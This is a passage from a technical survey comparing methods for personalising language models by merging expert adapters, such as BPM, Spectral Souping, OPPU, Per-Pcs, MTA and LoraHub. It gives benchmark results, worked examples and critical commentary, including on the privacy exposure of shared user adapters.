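| Base model | 76.8 / 76.7 | 74.6 / 76.4 | 71.3 / 81.4 |
| Maximum-likelihood coefficients | 28.4 / 43.9 | 44.7 / 45.4 | 43.4 / 46.3 |
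| Signed coefficients | 24.3 / 50.2 | 15.6 / 19.2 | 33.2 / 33.7 |
| Written principles, uniform merge | 74.4 / 88.6 | 48.2 / 59.5 | 44.0 / 52.6 |
| Written principles, base model | 63.9 / 73.2 | 50.2 / 60.3 | 52.0 / 61.0 |
| Private DPO adapter | 37.9 / 57.6 | 7.9 / 16.0 | 36.1 / 49.0 |

The private adapter won on all three tasks at 100 choices, overwhelmingly so on captions. With 500 choices, BPM drew about level on stories and moved ahead on summaries, though the summaries lead disappears when undecided verdicts count as half a win (51.0%). It's odd that more data helped BPM more than the adapter, because an adapter has far more capacity to use it. Part of the reason may be that the DPO run was rather short and fixed at 40 steps for both amounts of data. A developer who can train an adapter for each user has little reason in these results to use BPM, whose advantage is that it avoids this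 training.

Written principles are harder to dismiss as an alternative to BPM because they also need few resources. The uniform merge, when given these principles, narrowly beat BPM on captions and stories after 100 choices but lost on both after 500. The models tested had only 2 to 4 billion weights, and a larger one might follow written principles better. A developer could also give the principles to BPM's merge, but the comparison doesn't include that.

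Signed coefficients clearly beat BPM on captions and stories at both budgets. This may be partly because BPM's coefficients can't go below zero, so it can ignore a reward but can't move away from it. For example, the caption library has an expert apparently trained to raise reading grade. The picture-book persona wants captions that a six-year-old can read, so its coefficient for that expert should be negative. The advantage didn't come from the way the experts were merged. The signed merges add deltas and BPM averages LoRA factors, but the signed coefficients still won by similar margins when both methods added deltas.

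Maximum-likelihood coefficients can't be negative either, yet they beat BPM in all six comparisons. BPM averages over every plausible set of weights, which probably leaves its mixtures too close to equal, particularly when the library is large. Moving coefficients towards equality isn't always a mistake, though. When Shen and colleagues moved the maximum-likelihood coefficients part of the way, the result after 100 choices beat BPM on summaries but lost to it on captions and stories.

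BPM has the advantage of more stable coefficients when there are few choices. Shen and colleagues fitted each persona's coefficients to three different samples of choices and added up the absolute differences between the fits. With 25 choices on radiology summaries, the average difference was 0.11 for BPM and 1.00 for maximum likelihood, on a scale where 2 means no overlap. This stability is useful if a user's assistant would otherwise change character after every few clicks. But BPM is stable partly because its coefficients are still close to those of the uniform merge, which never change.

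### Learning the rewards from other users

BPM treats each user separately and takes the list of rewards as given. LoRe and another earlier method, PReF, learn the rewards from many people's choices instead. Both write user u's reward as

r_u(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Jφ_J(x, y)

where the base rewards φ are common to everyone and the weights w belong to the user. This is how recommendation systems predict a person's film ratings from a few hidden factors.

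LoRe fits the base rewards and all the training users' weights together, by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. It then freezes the base rewards and fits a newcomer's weights to that person's few choices. On PRISM, with fewer than four choices on average from each of 643 new users, it predicted 71.0% of their other choices correctly, compared with 61.0% for a single reward model trained on everybody. With real annotators judging summaries of Reddit posts, and 50 choices from each new annotator, the scores were 66.2% and 60.0%. With more data from the training users, the single model improved and LoRe's advantage fell to 2.4 points.

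These are predictions of which existing answer a person will choose. To turn the weights into a merged model, a developer would have to train an expert for each learned reward, which the LoRe experiments don't include.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, went further and generated answers. Their method, PReF, uses the same formula but lets the weights be negative. It also chooses which questions to ask. For a pair of answers whose base rewards differ by φ, it measures the remaining uncertainty as

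√(φᵀH⁻¹φ), where H = βI + the sum of p(1 − p)φφᵀ over the pairs already answered

Here p is the predicted probability of the user's choice, I is the identity matrix and β is a small constant. Suppose the base rewards are length and warmth, β is 1, and the user has answered four questions about length alone, where p was 0.5 for each. The entry of H for length is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, while the entry for warmth is still 1. Another question about length would have an uncertainty of 0.71, and a question about warmth would have an uncertainty of 1, so PReF asks about warmth. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

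Shenfeld and colleagues then recruited 28 volunteers. Each made 15 choices to set the weights, then judged 15 more pairs without knowing that these were for evaluation. They preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's standard ones in 67% of cases (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is better evidence than tests on simulated personas, although the base rewards themselves came from simulated users.

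PReF also outperformed system prompts that PRISM's participants had written for themselves. Answers produced with those prompts beat unpersonalised answers 61.9% of the time, while PReF's answers did so 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. In this test, however, simulated versions of the participants both made the choices and judged the answers, so PReF, unlike the prompts, was fitted to the judge's preferences.

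PReF steers or selects the model's outputs while the model answers, rather than merging experts, so every request takes extra computation. Its methods for inferring weights and choosing questions can also be used for merging. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from more than six base rewards on PRISM, which suggests that a library might not need 29 experts if the rewards were well chosen. However, PReF needs several people to judge the same pairs of answers, and few datasets include such judgements.

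LoRe and PReF both estimate a single best set of weights for each user. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* that this treats a user with consistent tastes and one with scattered tastes as equally well understood. Their method uses a small network to estimate the user's position in a space of preferences from each choice, along with the variance of that estimate. It averages these estimates, giving more influence to those with lower variance, and derives the weights from the user's distance to a set of shared reference points. Computing a new user's weights therefore takes one pass through the network and no fitting. The method predicted choices better than LoRe and PReF on all three benchmarks used to evaluate LoRe.

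The averaging formula only partly does what the argument requires, because disagreement between a user's choices doesn't raise the uncertainty unless the network already gave the individual choices high variances. For example, if two choices suggest positions of 0.2 and 0.8, with variances of 0.1 and 0.3, the combined estimate is 0.35 with a variance of 0.075. If both choices suggest 0.2, with the same variances as before, the combined variance is still 0.075.

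### Spectral Souping

A developer may not need separate reward scores to infer the coefficients, because each expert already contains an implicit reward model. Spectral Souping, a method by Chow and colleagues, relies on this. It works with *logits*, the scores a language model assigns to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities.

If an expert is trained to perfection on one reward, with penalty β for departing from the base model, its logit for a token equals the base model's logit plus Q/β, apart from a constant that has no effect on the probabilities. Q is the total reward, less the penalty, that the expert can expect after choosing that token. The difference between the expert's logits and the base model's therefore shows how much the expert values each token. Spectral Souping adds up these differences:

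mixed logits = z₀ + λ₁(z₁ − z₀) + … + λₙ(zₙ − z₀)

where z₀ holds the base model's logits and z₁ to zₙ the experts'. The coefficients can be negative and needn't add up to 1.

An expert that gives a token a very low probability can nearly rule it out when logits are mixed, but not when probabilities are averaged. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and one expert gives the first a probability of 50% while another gives it 0.01%. Averaging the probabilities gives 25%, while mixing the logits in equal parts gives 1%.

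The coefficients come from the user's choices. For each pair, the system measures how much more each expert favours the chosen answer over the rejected one, relative to the base model. This is the same scaled log-ratio that does the work of a reward in DPO. If Δ₁ to Δₙ are these amounts, the model of the user is

P(user makes this choice) = σ(λ₁Δ₁ + … + λₙΔₙ)

Finding the λs that best fit the choices is ordinary logistic regression, which is fast and has no false optima. This method fits the mixture's coefficients directly, whereas BPM infers preference weights and relies on them to work as coefficients.

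Chow and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a small library to be enough. They assume that every reward is a linear function of the base model's internal features, and that only a limited stretch of recent text matters. They show that Q for any reward is then also a linear function of those features. Each expert therefore corresponds to a vector ν in the feature space, and so does the user's ideal model. If the user's vector is a weighted sum of the experts' vectors, some mixture of the experts reproduces the ideal model exactly.

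When it isn't, they bound how far the mixture falls short of the ideal model. In outline, the shortfall is at most the sum of three terms:

- the distance between the user's vector and the nearest available mixture of the experts' vectors
- the mismatch between the user's preference weights and the coefficients, after rescaling the coefficients' absolute values to add up to 1
- a penalty for negative coefficients

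The distance term falls to zero if the library is rich enough, but the other two terms can remain. The bound may therefore allow a sizeable shortfall even when the mixture is identical to the ideal model, for example because the right mixture has a negative coefficient. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the bound isn't tight. It also doesn't strictly cover their experiments, because the theory assumes that the experts share the base model's features and differ only in the output layer, whereas the LoRA adapters change every intermediate layer. If only the output layer changed, adding the experts' deltas would give exactly the same result as mixing their logits.

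Chow and colleagues ran experiments on three tasks, each with five simulated users: general assistance (30 experts), rewriting prompts for an image generator (32) and sleep coaching (15). As an upper limit, they used RLHF to train a separate model for each user. Spectral Souping reached 83% of these models' performance on general assistance, 88% on image prompts and 72% on sleep coaching. The comparison didn't include the unadapted base model, so these figures don't show how much of the possible improvement the mixtures captured.

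Removing experts at random made performance fall sharply once fewer than 7 remained for general assistance, 5 for image prompts and 13 for sleep coaching. Users in the general assistance task judged answers that differed on four basic attributes, so most of its 30 experts were probably redundant. Sleep coaching had the weakest result and a library barely above its threshold, so more experts, or more varied ones, might have helped.

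As with any mixing of outputs, the main drawback is the extra computation at serving time. Chow and colleagues offer a version that seems to need less computation, which samples tokens from the base model and uses the experts to accept or reject them. It performed almost as well, but it rejects most of its samples when the user's ideal model is far from the base model.

Shen and colleagues' tests give some independent support to the way Spectral Souping fits its coefficients. They fitted signed coefficients with the same regression, but used standardised reward scores in place of the experts' log-ratios and merged the weights instead of the logits. Personas preferred the results to BPM's in 14 of 15 comparisons across the three tasks and five budgets, and the other was a draw. A developer could therefore fit signed coefficients in this way and still serve a single merged model.

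### Continuing feedback

A user who has just signed up may not want to judge even 15 pairs of answers. The alternative is to start from the uniform merge, or from a description, and adjust the mixture as the user works. Chow and colleagues give a simple rule for this. The system stores a current estimate of the coefficients, λ, and a matrix S that records how uncertain each one is. After a choice with expert differences Δ, to which the system had given probability p, it updates both:

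new S⁻¹ = old S⁻¹ + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ

new λ = old λ + (1 − p) × new S × Δ

A surprising choice has a low p and moves the coefficients further. With one expert, a starting estimate of 0, an uncertainty of 1 and Δ = 1, the first choice has a probability of 0.5, so S falls to 0.8 and λ rises to 0.4. A second choice in the same direction is less surprising and raises λ only to 0.67, while a choice in the opposite direction would bring it back to about 0. These updates take far less computation than running the experts on the two answers. Chow and colleagues say that the rule extends easily to verdicts of "good" or "bad" on a single answer, which users are more likely to give in ordinary use than comparisons.

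The uncertainty would help in deciding when to stop asking questions, but current estimates of it are unreliable. In simulations, Shen and colleagues checked how often ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so. After ten choices, the ranges from this update rule were far too wide and contained it 99.9% of the time. BPM's ranges contained it 88.9% of the time, close to the 90% target, but ranges taken from its prior alone, ignoring the choices, contained it 89.8% of the time and were no wider. The simulated users were also drawn from that prior. When Shen and colleagues instead gave BPM a prior that expected more even weights than the simulated users had, its ranges for the preference weights contained the true values only 71% to 77% of the time.

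The update rule also never discounts old feedback. S can only shrink, so each new choice tends to count for less, and a user whose tastes change after a year of feedback would have to make many new choices before the mixture matched their new tastes. A developer could let S grow a little between sessions so that recent choices count for more, but then the mixture would never quite settle.

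## Building a user's module from other users' modules

Each expert in the libraries described so far represents a preference or a reward, but a module can also represent a person. If a newcomer labels films similarly to two existing users, a developer can build the newcomer's module from theirs without knowing what the three have in common. These methods learn from what people have already written, rated or labelled, rather than from choices between pairs of answers.

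### The LaMP benchmark

Researchers test nearly all of these methods on LaMP. Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, in *LaMP*, assembled seven tasks from existing records, and *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) still calls it the standard testbed for personalising through prompts. The model has a user's history and must predict one of the following:

- which of two candidate papers a researcher cited in a given paper
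- which of 15 tags a user gave a film, from the film's description
- how many stars a user gave a product, from the text of the user's review
- the headline a journalist wrote for an article
- the title a researcher gave a paper, from its abstract
- the subject line of an email
- a user's original tweet, from a neutral paraphrase

Most studies leave out the emails, which come from a private collection. The usual measures are accuracy for citations and tags, the average error in stars for ratings, and, for the writing tasks, ROUGE-1, which is the overlap between the model's words and the user's own. LaMP therefore measures imitation, which isn't necessarily what a user wants from an assistant. Some of the tasks also depend only loosely on the person. The rating is often clear from the review, whoever wrote it, and guessing gets half the citations right.

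### One adapter per user

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) introduced OPPU, the private-adapter method mentioned earlier, in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*. They first adapted Llama 2 7B to each task by fine-tuning it on examples from people other than the test users. They then trained a rank-8 adapter on each test user's history. If the history contained inputs and outputs, such as films and tags, the adapter learned to predict the outputs from the inputs. If it contained only text, such as old tweets, the adapter learned to predict the next token.

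The test users were the 100 with the longest histories. Accuracy on film tags rose from 47.8% to 60.0%, and the average rating error fell from 0.223 stars to 0.179. But the adapter alone didn't always beat text in the prompt. On tweets, retrieving one item from the history gave a ROUGE-1 of 0.568, compared with 0.539 for the adapter. On citations, a written profile reached 75.6% and the adapter 68.3%, while the adapter, a profile and one retrieved item together reached 79.7%.

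The adapter is most useful when nothing in the user's history resembles the query. Tan and colleagues tested this by keeping only the 100 history items least similar to each query. Retrieval then got 62.6% of citations right, compared with 65.9% for the model without personalisation, while the adapter stayed at 68.3%.

*Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024) puts OPPU's requirements at 17 megabytes of storage per user and about 20 minutes of training on one graphics chip (GPU) for the rating task. The storage figure roughly matches the 4.19 million numbers in the earlier calculation, stored at four bytes each instead of two. A million users would need 17 terabytes and 38 years of GPU time. The training estimate is uncertain, though. *PROPER* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports training 100 OPPU adapters in 146 minutes on a faster chip, or less than three GPU-years per million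 users. Either way, the developer would have to repeat the training as users' histories grew.

Sparse histories are harder to handle. Zhang and colleagues say that the most active 10% of users supply 85% of the data, so the average user in that group has about 50 times as much data as the average user outside it. OPPU's main results come from very active users.

Sui and colleagues found that users' updates overlap, which is another reason to share modules. OPPU's adapters also look alike, with cosine similarities generally between 0.4 and 0.7, but that calculation compared the adapters' stored low-rank matrices, A and B, rather than their product, which is the actual change to the model's weights. Two adapters that started from the same random A could therefore look alike even if they had learned different things.

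### Assembling an adapter from pieces

Personalized Pieces, or Per-Pcs, takes parts of several people's adapters and puts them together for someone new. A piece is the pair of thin matrices, B and A, that corrects one weight matrix. The method works as follows:

1. Turn each user's history into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. Group the users into 50 clusters, and ask the most active user in each to be a sharer.
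2. Train an OPPU adapter for each sharer and cut it into pieces.
3. Give each piece a gate, a vector g that multiplies the piece's contribution by σ(g·v), where v is the input to the weight matrix. Train only the gates, for about 50 steps, so that each one learns which inputs its piece is useful for.
4. Run the new user's history through the model. At each weight matrix, compare the inputs with every sharer's gate and keep the pieces that match best. Add their deltas, giving better matches more weight, and pass the result on to the next layer.
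5. Average the resulting adapters over all the items in the history.

The new user's adapter needs no training, and the system stores only a list of pieces and their weights. In Tan and colleagues' tests, this used about 38 times less storage and 7 times less computation than OPPU. The storage ratio should grow with the number of users, because they all draw on the same pool.

Per-Pcs averaged 99.3% of OPPU's performance on the classification tasks, but this figure varied widely by task. On 100 randomly chosen users, it got 41.0% of film tags right, compared with 46.3% for OPPU and 34.0% without personalisation. On citations it did better than OPPU, 59.2% to 56.0%. Its performance relative to OPPU was best for users with fewer than 20 history items, who should benefit most from borrowing from others.

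The rating result may be fragile. Tan and colleagues reported an average error of 0.262 stars. Kim, Shin and Kim (2025) tried to reproduce it in *Personalized Language Models via Privacy-Preserving Evolutionary Model Merging*, but their best error was 0.503, much worse than the 0.291 of their model without personalisation. They suggest that Per-Pcs is sensitive to its training settings.

### Learning from groups first

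PROPER doesn't reuse finished adapters. It trains in three stages, each of which learns what the previous one missed:

1. **Population.** An ordinary LoRA adapter learns the task from everyone except the test users, and the developer folds it into the base model.
2. **Group.** Several adapters train together, with a router that weights them using both the text and a learned vector for the user. A penalty discourages the router from giving different users the same weights, so that the adapters specialise in different groups.
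3. **User.** A private adapter trains on one person's history, while the earlier adapters stay fixed.

The router never assigns a user entirely to one group. With five groups, its formula keeps each group's weight between about 9% and about 65%.

On film tags, accuracy was 59.3% after the first stage, 70.1% after the second and 74.7% after the third, compared with 61.3% for the better of two versions of OPPU. But a router given only the text, with no information about the user, reached 65.9%, so more than half of the second stage's gain did not depend on knowing who the user was. On scholarly titles, the later stages did not improve ROUGE-1, which went from 0.491 to 0.488 and stayed below OPPU's 0.519.

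Zhang and colleagues also tested PROPER on two tasks with the 100 least active users. Its rating error was 0.303 stars, compared with 0.327 for OPPU, and its ROUGE-1 score on titles was 0.522, compared with 0.472. This supports the case for learning from groups when a user has little data. PROPER doesn't save storage, because every user still has a private adapter as large as OPPU's. It also took longer to train, at 180 minutes per 100 users compared with 146.

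### Merge, then adapt

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MTA*, combine borrowing from other users with a small amount of private training. MTA stands for merge-then-adapt.

As in Per-Pcs, the system clusters users by their histories and picks the most active user in each cluster, here called an anchor. It then trains one LoRA adapter on each anchor's history, and these adapters form the bank.

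**Merging.** For a new user, the system finds the anchors whose histories have the highest cosine similarity to the user's own. It merges the two nearest adapters, with coefficients in proportion to similarity:

λ₁ = sim₁/(sim₁ + sim₂) and λ₂ = sim₂/(sim₁ + sim₂)

Similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 give coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4. If both anchors are close to the user, the coefficients are nearly equal. For example, similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 give coefficients of 0.53 and 0.47.

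**Adapting.** The system adds the merged adapter to the base weights and freezes the result. It then trains a rank-4 adapter on the user's history, and the user's final weights are

W + merged delta + BA

where only B and A are private. An adapter this small can learn little from ten examples, but the merge gives it a better starting point than the bare base model.

As in Per-Pcs, the merge takes almost no storage, but the system must store each user's private adapter. At rank 4, this adapter is half the size of a rank-8 adapter on the same matrices, so storage for a million users would fall from 17 terabytes to 8.5. MTA also still needs a short training run for each user.

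Li and colleagues tested MTA with Llama 3 8B on five LaMP tasks, using 100 users with short histories for each task. A short history was 10 items for film tags and headlines, 50 for citations and titles, and 100 for ratings. None of the test users had contributed to the bank. In the table, the retrieval column gives the best result from retrieving one, three or five items. Lower scores are better for ratings.

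| Task | Retrieval | OPPU | Per-Pcs | PROPER | MTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, accuracy | .5085 | .5085 | .5339 | .5169 | .5424 |
| Film tags, accuracy | .4028 | .4167 | .3611 | .4306 | .4444 |
| Ratings, average error | .3964 | .2432 | .2162 | .2072 | .1982 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | .1928 | .2144 | .1891 | .2152 | .2399 |
| Titles, ROUGE-1 | .4926 | .4836 | .4958 | .5122 | .5291 |

MTA comes first in every row, but some of its leads are tiny. Every citation score is a multiple of 1/118, which suggests a test of 118 questions. MTA's .5424 would then be 64 right answers, compared with 63 for Per-Pcs and 60 for OPPU and retrieval. Random guessing would get 59 right on average, and 64 or more about one time in five. The film scores fit a test of 72 questions, with MTA one answer ahead of PROPER. The rating errors fit a test of 111 reviews, with MTA wrong by 22 stars in total and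 PROPER by 23. Li and colleagues report that the leads are statistically significant, but a lead of one question is hard to trust. The headline and title results are more convincing.

PROPER also scored a higher F1 than MTA on film tags (.3161 vs. .2592). F1 combines how often the model is right when it predicts a tag with the share of that tag's true cases it finds.

The prompting baseline could have been stronger. The comparison includes retrieval but not a written profile, which beat the private adapter on citations in the OPPU tests.

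### What each stage of MTA adds

Li and colleagues also ran the last two stages separately.

| Task | Private adapter only | Merge only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, accuracy | .5254 | .5339 | .5424 |
| Film tags, accuracy | .2917 | .3611 | .4444 |
| Ratings, average error | .3514 | .2342 | .1982 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | .1757 | .2374 | .2399 |
| Titles, ROUGE-1 | .4885 | .5043 | .5291 |

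The merge accounted for nearly all of the improvement on headlines and most of it on ratings. On titles, adding the merge to private training raised ROUGE-1 by about 0.041, and adding private training to the merge raised it by about 0.025.

On film tags, the private adapter alone had exactly the same accuracy and F1 as retrieval with one item, so the training may not have changed any answers. That would be unsurprising, since three passes over ten examples in batches of eight allow only a handful of weight updates. Oddly, though, the same training on top of the merge produced six more correct answers out of 72.

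The ablations also don't show why the merge helps. The anchors have long histories of the same task, so almost any anchor's adapter might teach the model how to write headlines or assign stars. Merging two random anchors would show how much the benefit depends on finding similar people, but Li and colleagues don't report that test. Some indirect evidence suggests that similarity matters. When they merged between two and eight anchors, titles were best with two and ratings with three, and they attribute the decline on titles to less relevant people. Headlines also improved as the bank grew from 50 anchors to 100, and a larger bank is more likely to contain a close match.

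A user who resembles nobody in the bank will gain less, and the bank becomes outdated as the anchor users' interests change. A larger private adapter doesn't necessarily compensate, since rank 16 did worse than smaller ranks on both tasks tested.

### What a shared module can reveal

An adapter trained on someone's emails or tweets may contain private information. Anyone who can run it can see how it answers questions on the owner's behalf, and with the right prompts might get it to repeat text from those emails or tweets. Users with the longest histories bear most of this risk, because Per-Pcs and MTA both choose them as sources.

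Per-Pcs reduces the exposure by letting people share only some pieces of their modules. It performed about as well with 20% of each sharer's pieces as with all of them, but Tan and colleagues didn't test whether someone could recover private facts from that 20%. MTA merges two whole adapters, which dilutes each anchor's contribution but doesn't remove it.

If an anchor asked a company to delete their data, the company would have to replace that anchor's adapter in every merge that used it, and would probably also have to retrain the private adapters built on top.

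Kim, Shin and Kim made privacy part of the search for merge coefficients. Their method, PriME, starts with the three sharers most similar to the new user. An evolutionary algorithm proposes a set of coefficients, builds the merged adapter and runs it on the user's history. It scores the merge as

fit to the user − α × average similarity to the sharers

and uses the scores to choose the next set. Similarity here means how closely the merged adapter's predictions match those of each sharer's own adapter on the same inputs, and α sets how much privacy counts. Suppose one merge has a fit of 0.55 and a similarity of 0.60, and another has 0.53 and 0.50. The first wins when α is 0. When α is 2, the scores are −0.65 and −0.47, so the second wins.

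Because the search doesn't need gradients, it can optimise accuracy or ROUGE directly. On film tags, PriME reached 52.7%, compared with 42.8% for retrieval and 34.8% without personalisation. The gains were much smaller on other tasks, and on citations and tweets PriME did slightly worse than no personalisation. PriME also needs more computation than MTA's similarity formula, because the model has to answer questions from the user's history for every set of coefficients the search tries.

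With the privacy pressure α set to 2, PriME's accuracy on film tags barely changed, and its predictions were no more similar to the sharers' than those of Per-Pcs. At α = 5, similarity fell by 12% and accuracy by about 3%. Kim and colleagues think moderate values of α help slightly by preventing overfitting to the user's history.

This measure is only a rough stand-in for privacy. At α = 5, the merged adapter still chose the same tag as the nearest sharer's adapter 52.0% of the time, down from 58.5% at α = 0. The system picked that sharer for having similar tastes, which may explain much of the agreement. Two adapters could also disagree about film tags while one still reproduced a sentence from the other's training data. PriME places no formal limit on what an attacker could extract. Whoever runs the search also needs the sharers' complete adapters, so the method can protect sharers only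 from people who receive the merged module.

### Generating an adapter from a profile

A developer can avoid storing other people's adapters by training a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Earlier hypernetworks, such as Text-to-LoRA, produced an adapter from a description of a task. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* introduces Profile-to-PEFT, which produces an adapter from a user's written profile or history, with no training for that user.

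*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) describes a version for phones. The developer trains one hypernetwork for all users. On the phone, the hypernetwork turns the user's text into a vector, which it uses to compute coefficients for combining a set of shared matrices into the user's adapter. The phone needs to do this only once, or occasionally, and can then delete the hypernetwork and keep the adapter.

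This is still a weighted combination of shared parts, much like a merge, but the parts are trained on many users together, so none of them is one person's adapter. That should make it harder to trace a part back to its source, though training on people's histories can still leave private details in the weights. The user's own history can stay on the phone. A hypernetwork probably shares MTA's weakness with unusual users, since it has to extrapolate for anyone unlike the people it was trained on.

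### Shifting hidden states instead of weights

*PerFit* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still trains a private part for each user but makes it much smaller. It changes the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and leaves the model's weights alone.

They first measured how personal information changes those hidden states. For each user, they ran the same queries with and without relevant personal details and calculated the difference between the average hidden states. On scholarly titles, four directions accounted for 80% of the variation in these differences, but 203 directions were needed to account for 95%. The users' differences also had a common direction, with individual variation around it.

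PerFit therefore learns one shift for everybody and then a further shift for each user. Both have the form

new x = x + Rᵀ(Wx + b − Rx)

Here x is the hidden state. R extracts a few coordinates of x, Wx + b gives their target values, and Rᵀ maps the difference between the target and current values back to a shift in x. This shift can move x only along the directions in R. For example, if x is (3, 5), R extracts only the first coordinate, and Wx + b is 4, then the new state is (4, 5).

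On average, PerFit used 92.3% fewer parameters than OPPU. Depending on the task, the private part was between 1.6% and 19% of the size of an OPPU adapter. Storage for a million users would shrink from 17 terabytes to between 0.3 and 3.2 terabytes.

The savings reduced performance only a little with Llama 2 7B. PerFit did better than OPPU on film tags, with 63.0% accuracy against 60.0%, and on headlines, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.207 against 0.191. The two methods tied on ratings and were almost level on titles. On tweets PerFit scored 0.525, below OPPU's 0.539 and slightly below the 0.527 of a single adapter shared by all users. The test users were again those with the longest histories, about 100 users for each task, so they needed other people's data least.

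## Reusing modules trained for other tasks

Per-Pcs and MTA reuse adapters from people who did the same task as the new user. Developers can also use adapters trained for other tasks. Hugging Face, a website where people publish models, hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters that contributors trained for their own purposes. If some mixture of these does a new task well, a developer with a few examples of the task could search for that mixture instead of training a module.

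### LoraHub

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LoraHub*, set out the basic procedure. Their base model was FLAN-T5-Large, a small instruction-following model, and they trained adapters on tasks from a collection of nearly 200. For a new task, LoraHub works as follows:

1. Pick 20 adapters at random.
2. Give each adapter one coefficient, w, which may be negative.
3. Combine the adapters and measure the loss L on five labelled examples of the new task.
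4. Change the coefficients to reduce L + α(|w₁| + … + |w₂₀|). The second term discourages extreme coefficients, which are a risk with only five examples.
5. Repeat for about 40 steps and keep the best combination.

The search in step 4 uses no gradients. An algorithm called CMA-ES draws sets of coefficients from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them, and then shifts and reshapes the distribution to favour the sets that scored well. Because the search only runs the model, it took about 5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 34 for training a LoRA adapter.

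LoraHub combines the factors instead of the deltas, so a negative coefficient doesn't actually subtract an adapter.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 tasks that language models found difficult.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 27.0 |
| Best single adapter, chosen on the five examples | 31.7 |
| LoraHub | 34.7 |
| Base model with the five examples in its prompt | 37.3 |
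| New LoRA adapter trained on the five examples | 37.7 |
| Full fine-tuning on the five examples | 42.1 |

A new adapter therefore beat the reused ones from the start. Huang and colleagues argued for LoraHub mainly because it takes less computation per query than putting examples in the prompt, which makes each query about five times as long. A new adapter also avoids the longer queries, though training it takes more memory.

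Three of the 27 tasks account for about 70% of LoraHub's total gain over the base model. The base model scored 0%, 0% and 6.7% on these multiple-choice tasks, far below chance, so its answers were probably in a form that the exact-match scoring rejected. The borrowed adapters may have helped largely by correcting the answer format.

### AdaMerging and π-Tuning

In *AdaMerging*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) use gradient descent to find coefficients that make the merged classifier confident on unlabelled inputs. They measure confidence by the entropy of its predictions, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each class. With two classes, entropy is 0.69 for an even split and 0.33 for a 90% to 10% split, and it approaches 0 as the model becomes certain. On their eight image tasks, the rank correlation between entropy and loss was 0.87, so confident predictions tended to be correct.

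Most of the improvement came from using finer-grained coefficients. Accuracy was 69.1% with one coefficient shared by all eight experts, 71.1% with a separate coefficient for each expert, and 80.1% with a separate coefficient for each layer of each expert.

Yang and colleagues also merged six experts and tested the merged model on two tasks that none of the six had learned, then repeated the test with a different two tasks left out. Accuracy rose from the base model's 48.5% to 84.0% on handwritten digits, from 31.4% to 60.9% on house numbers and from 45.5% to 56.1% on one set of satellite images. On another set of satellite images, it fell from 60.7% to 50.2%. Each omitted task was similar to one that a merged expert had learned. For example, the merge tested on handwritten digits included the house-number expert, so the gains are weak evidence that unrelated experts help.

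Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *π-Tuning*, choose the borrowed modules by similarity and continue to train them:

1. Train a new module on the new task.
2. For every module, calculate how sensitive the model's predictions are to each of the module's weights. The measure is the average squared gradient of log P(y | x), an approximation to the Fisher information.
3. Treat these sensitivities as a fingerprint of the task, and pick the modules whose fingerprints have the highest cosine similarity to the new one. The default is two.
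4. Mix the new module with the borrowed ones, using coefficients that are positive and add up to 1.
5. Train the coefficients and all the modules together on the new task.

| | LoraHub | AdaMerging | π-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 20 at random | None; uses every expert | The most similar, by Fisher information |
| Granularity | One coefficient per adapter | One per expert, or one per layer of each | One per module |
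| Tuning | Gradient-free search on labelled examples | Gradient descent on unlabelled inputs | Gradient descent on labelled examples, which also changes the modules |

Wu and colleagues compared their method with the right baseline, a new module trained on the same data. On eight image tasks with 16 examples per class, their method averaged 66.0%, compared with 61.5% for the new module alone. With the full datasets, the gain shrank from 4.5 points to 2.4. They used small adapters of an older design than LoRA and had trained the whole pool themselves.

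### A test with strangers' adapters

A pool of adapters that one team trained on a tidy set of tasks is easier to reuse than a pool gathered online. For *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) collected 958 public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, after discarding those with missing licences, wrong matrix shapes or corrupt values. Such faults are common enough to matter. *Audit Before You Merge*, by Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, also found public adapters that were built on a different version of the base model or barely changed its weights.

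The test covered 62 tasks, including school mathematics, science questions, inference in several languages and the classification of tweets. Each method had 100 labelled examples per task, 80 for training and 20 for validation. Liu and colleagues adjusted the older methods to fit the test. Their version of AdaMerging picked adapters at random and learned from the labels. Their version of π-Tuning based its fingerprints on the adapters' squared weights because the contributors' training data was not available.

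They also designed their own method after comparing many combinations of selection, granularity and tuning. It scores all 958 adapters on the new task's examples, keeps the best 30 and learns a separate coefficient for every matrix that each adapter changes. Llama has 32 layers with seven such matrices in each, so 30 adapters can require up to 6,720 coefficients. Selection alone requires running each of the 958 adapters on 100 examples. That is 95,800 answers for one new task, which would be hard to justify for each new user.

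The table shows average accuracy across the 62 tasks. In the right-hand column, the pool also includes a new adapter trained on the same 100 examples.

| Method | Borrowed adapters only | With the new adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 46.7% | – |
| New adapter alone | – | 65.7% |
| Equal average of 30 random adapters | 49.6% | 53.6% |
| TIES, 30 random adapters | 46.7% | 46.6% |
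| LoraHub | 56.3% | 66.3% |
| AdaMerging | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| π-Tuning | 66.8% | 66.8% |
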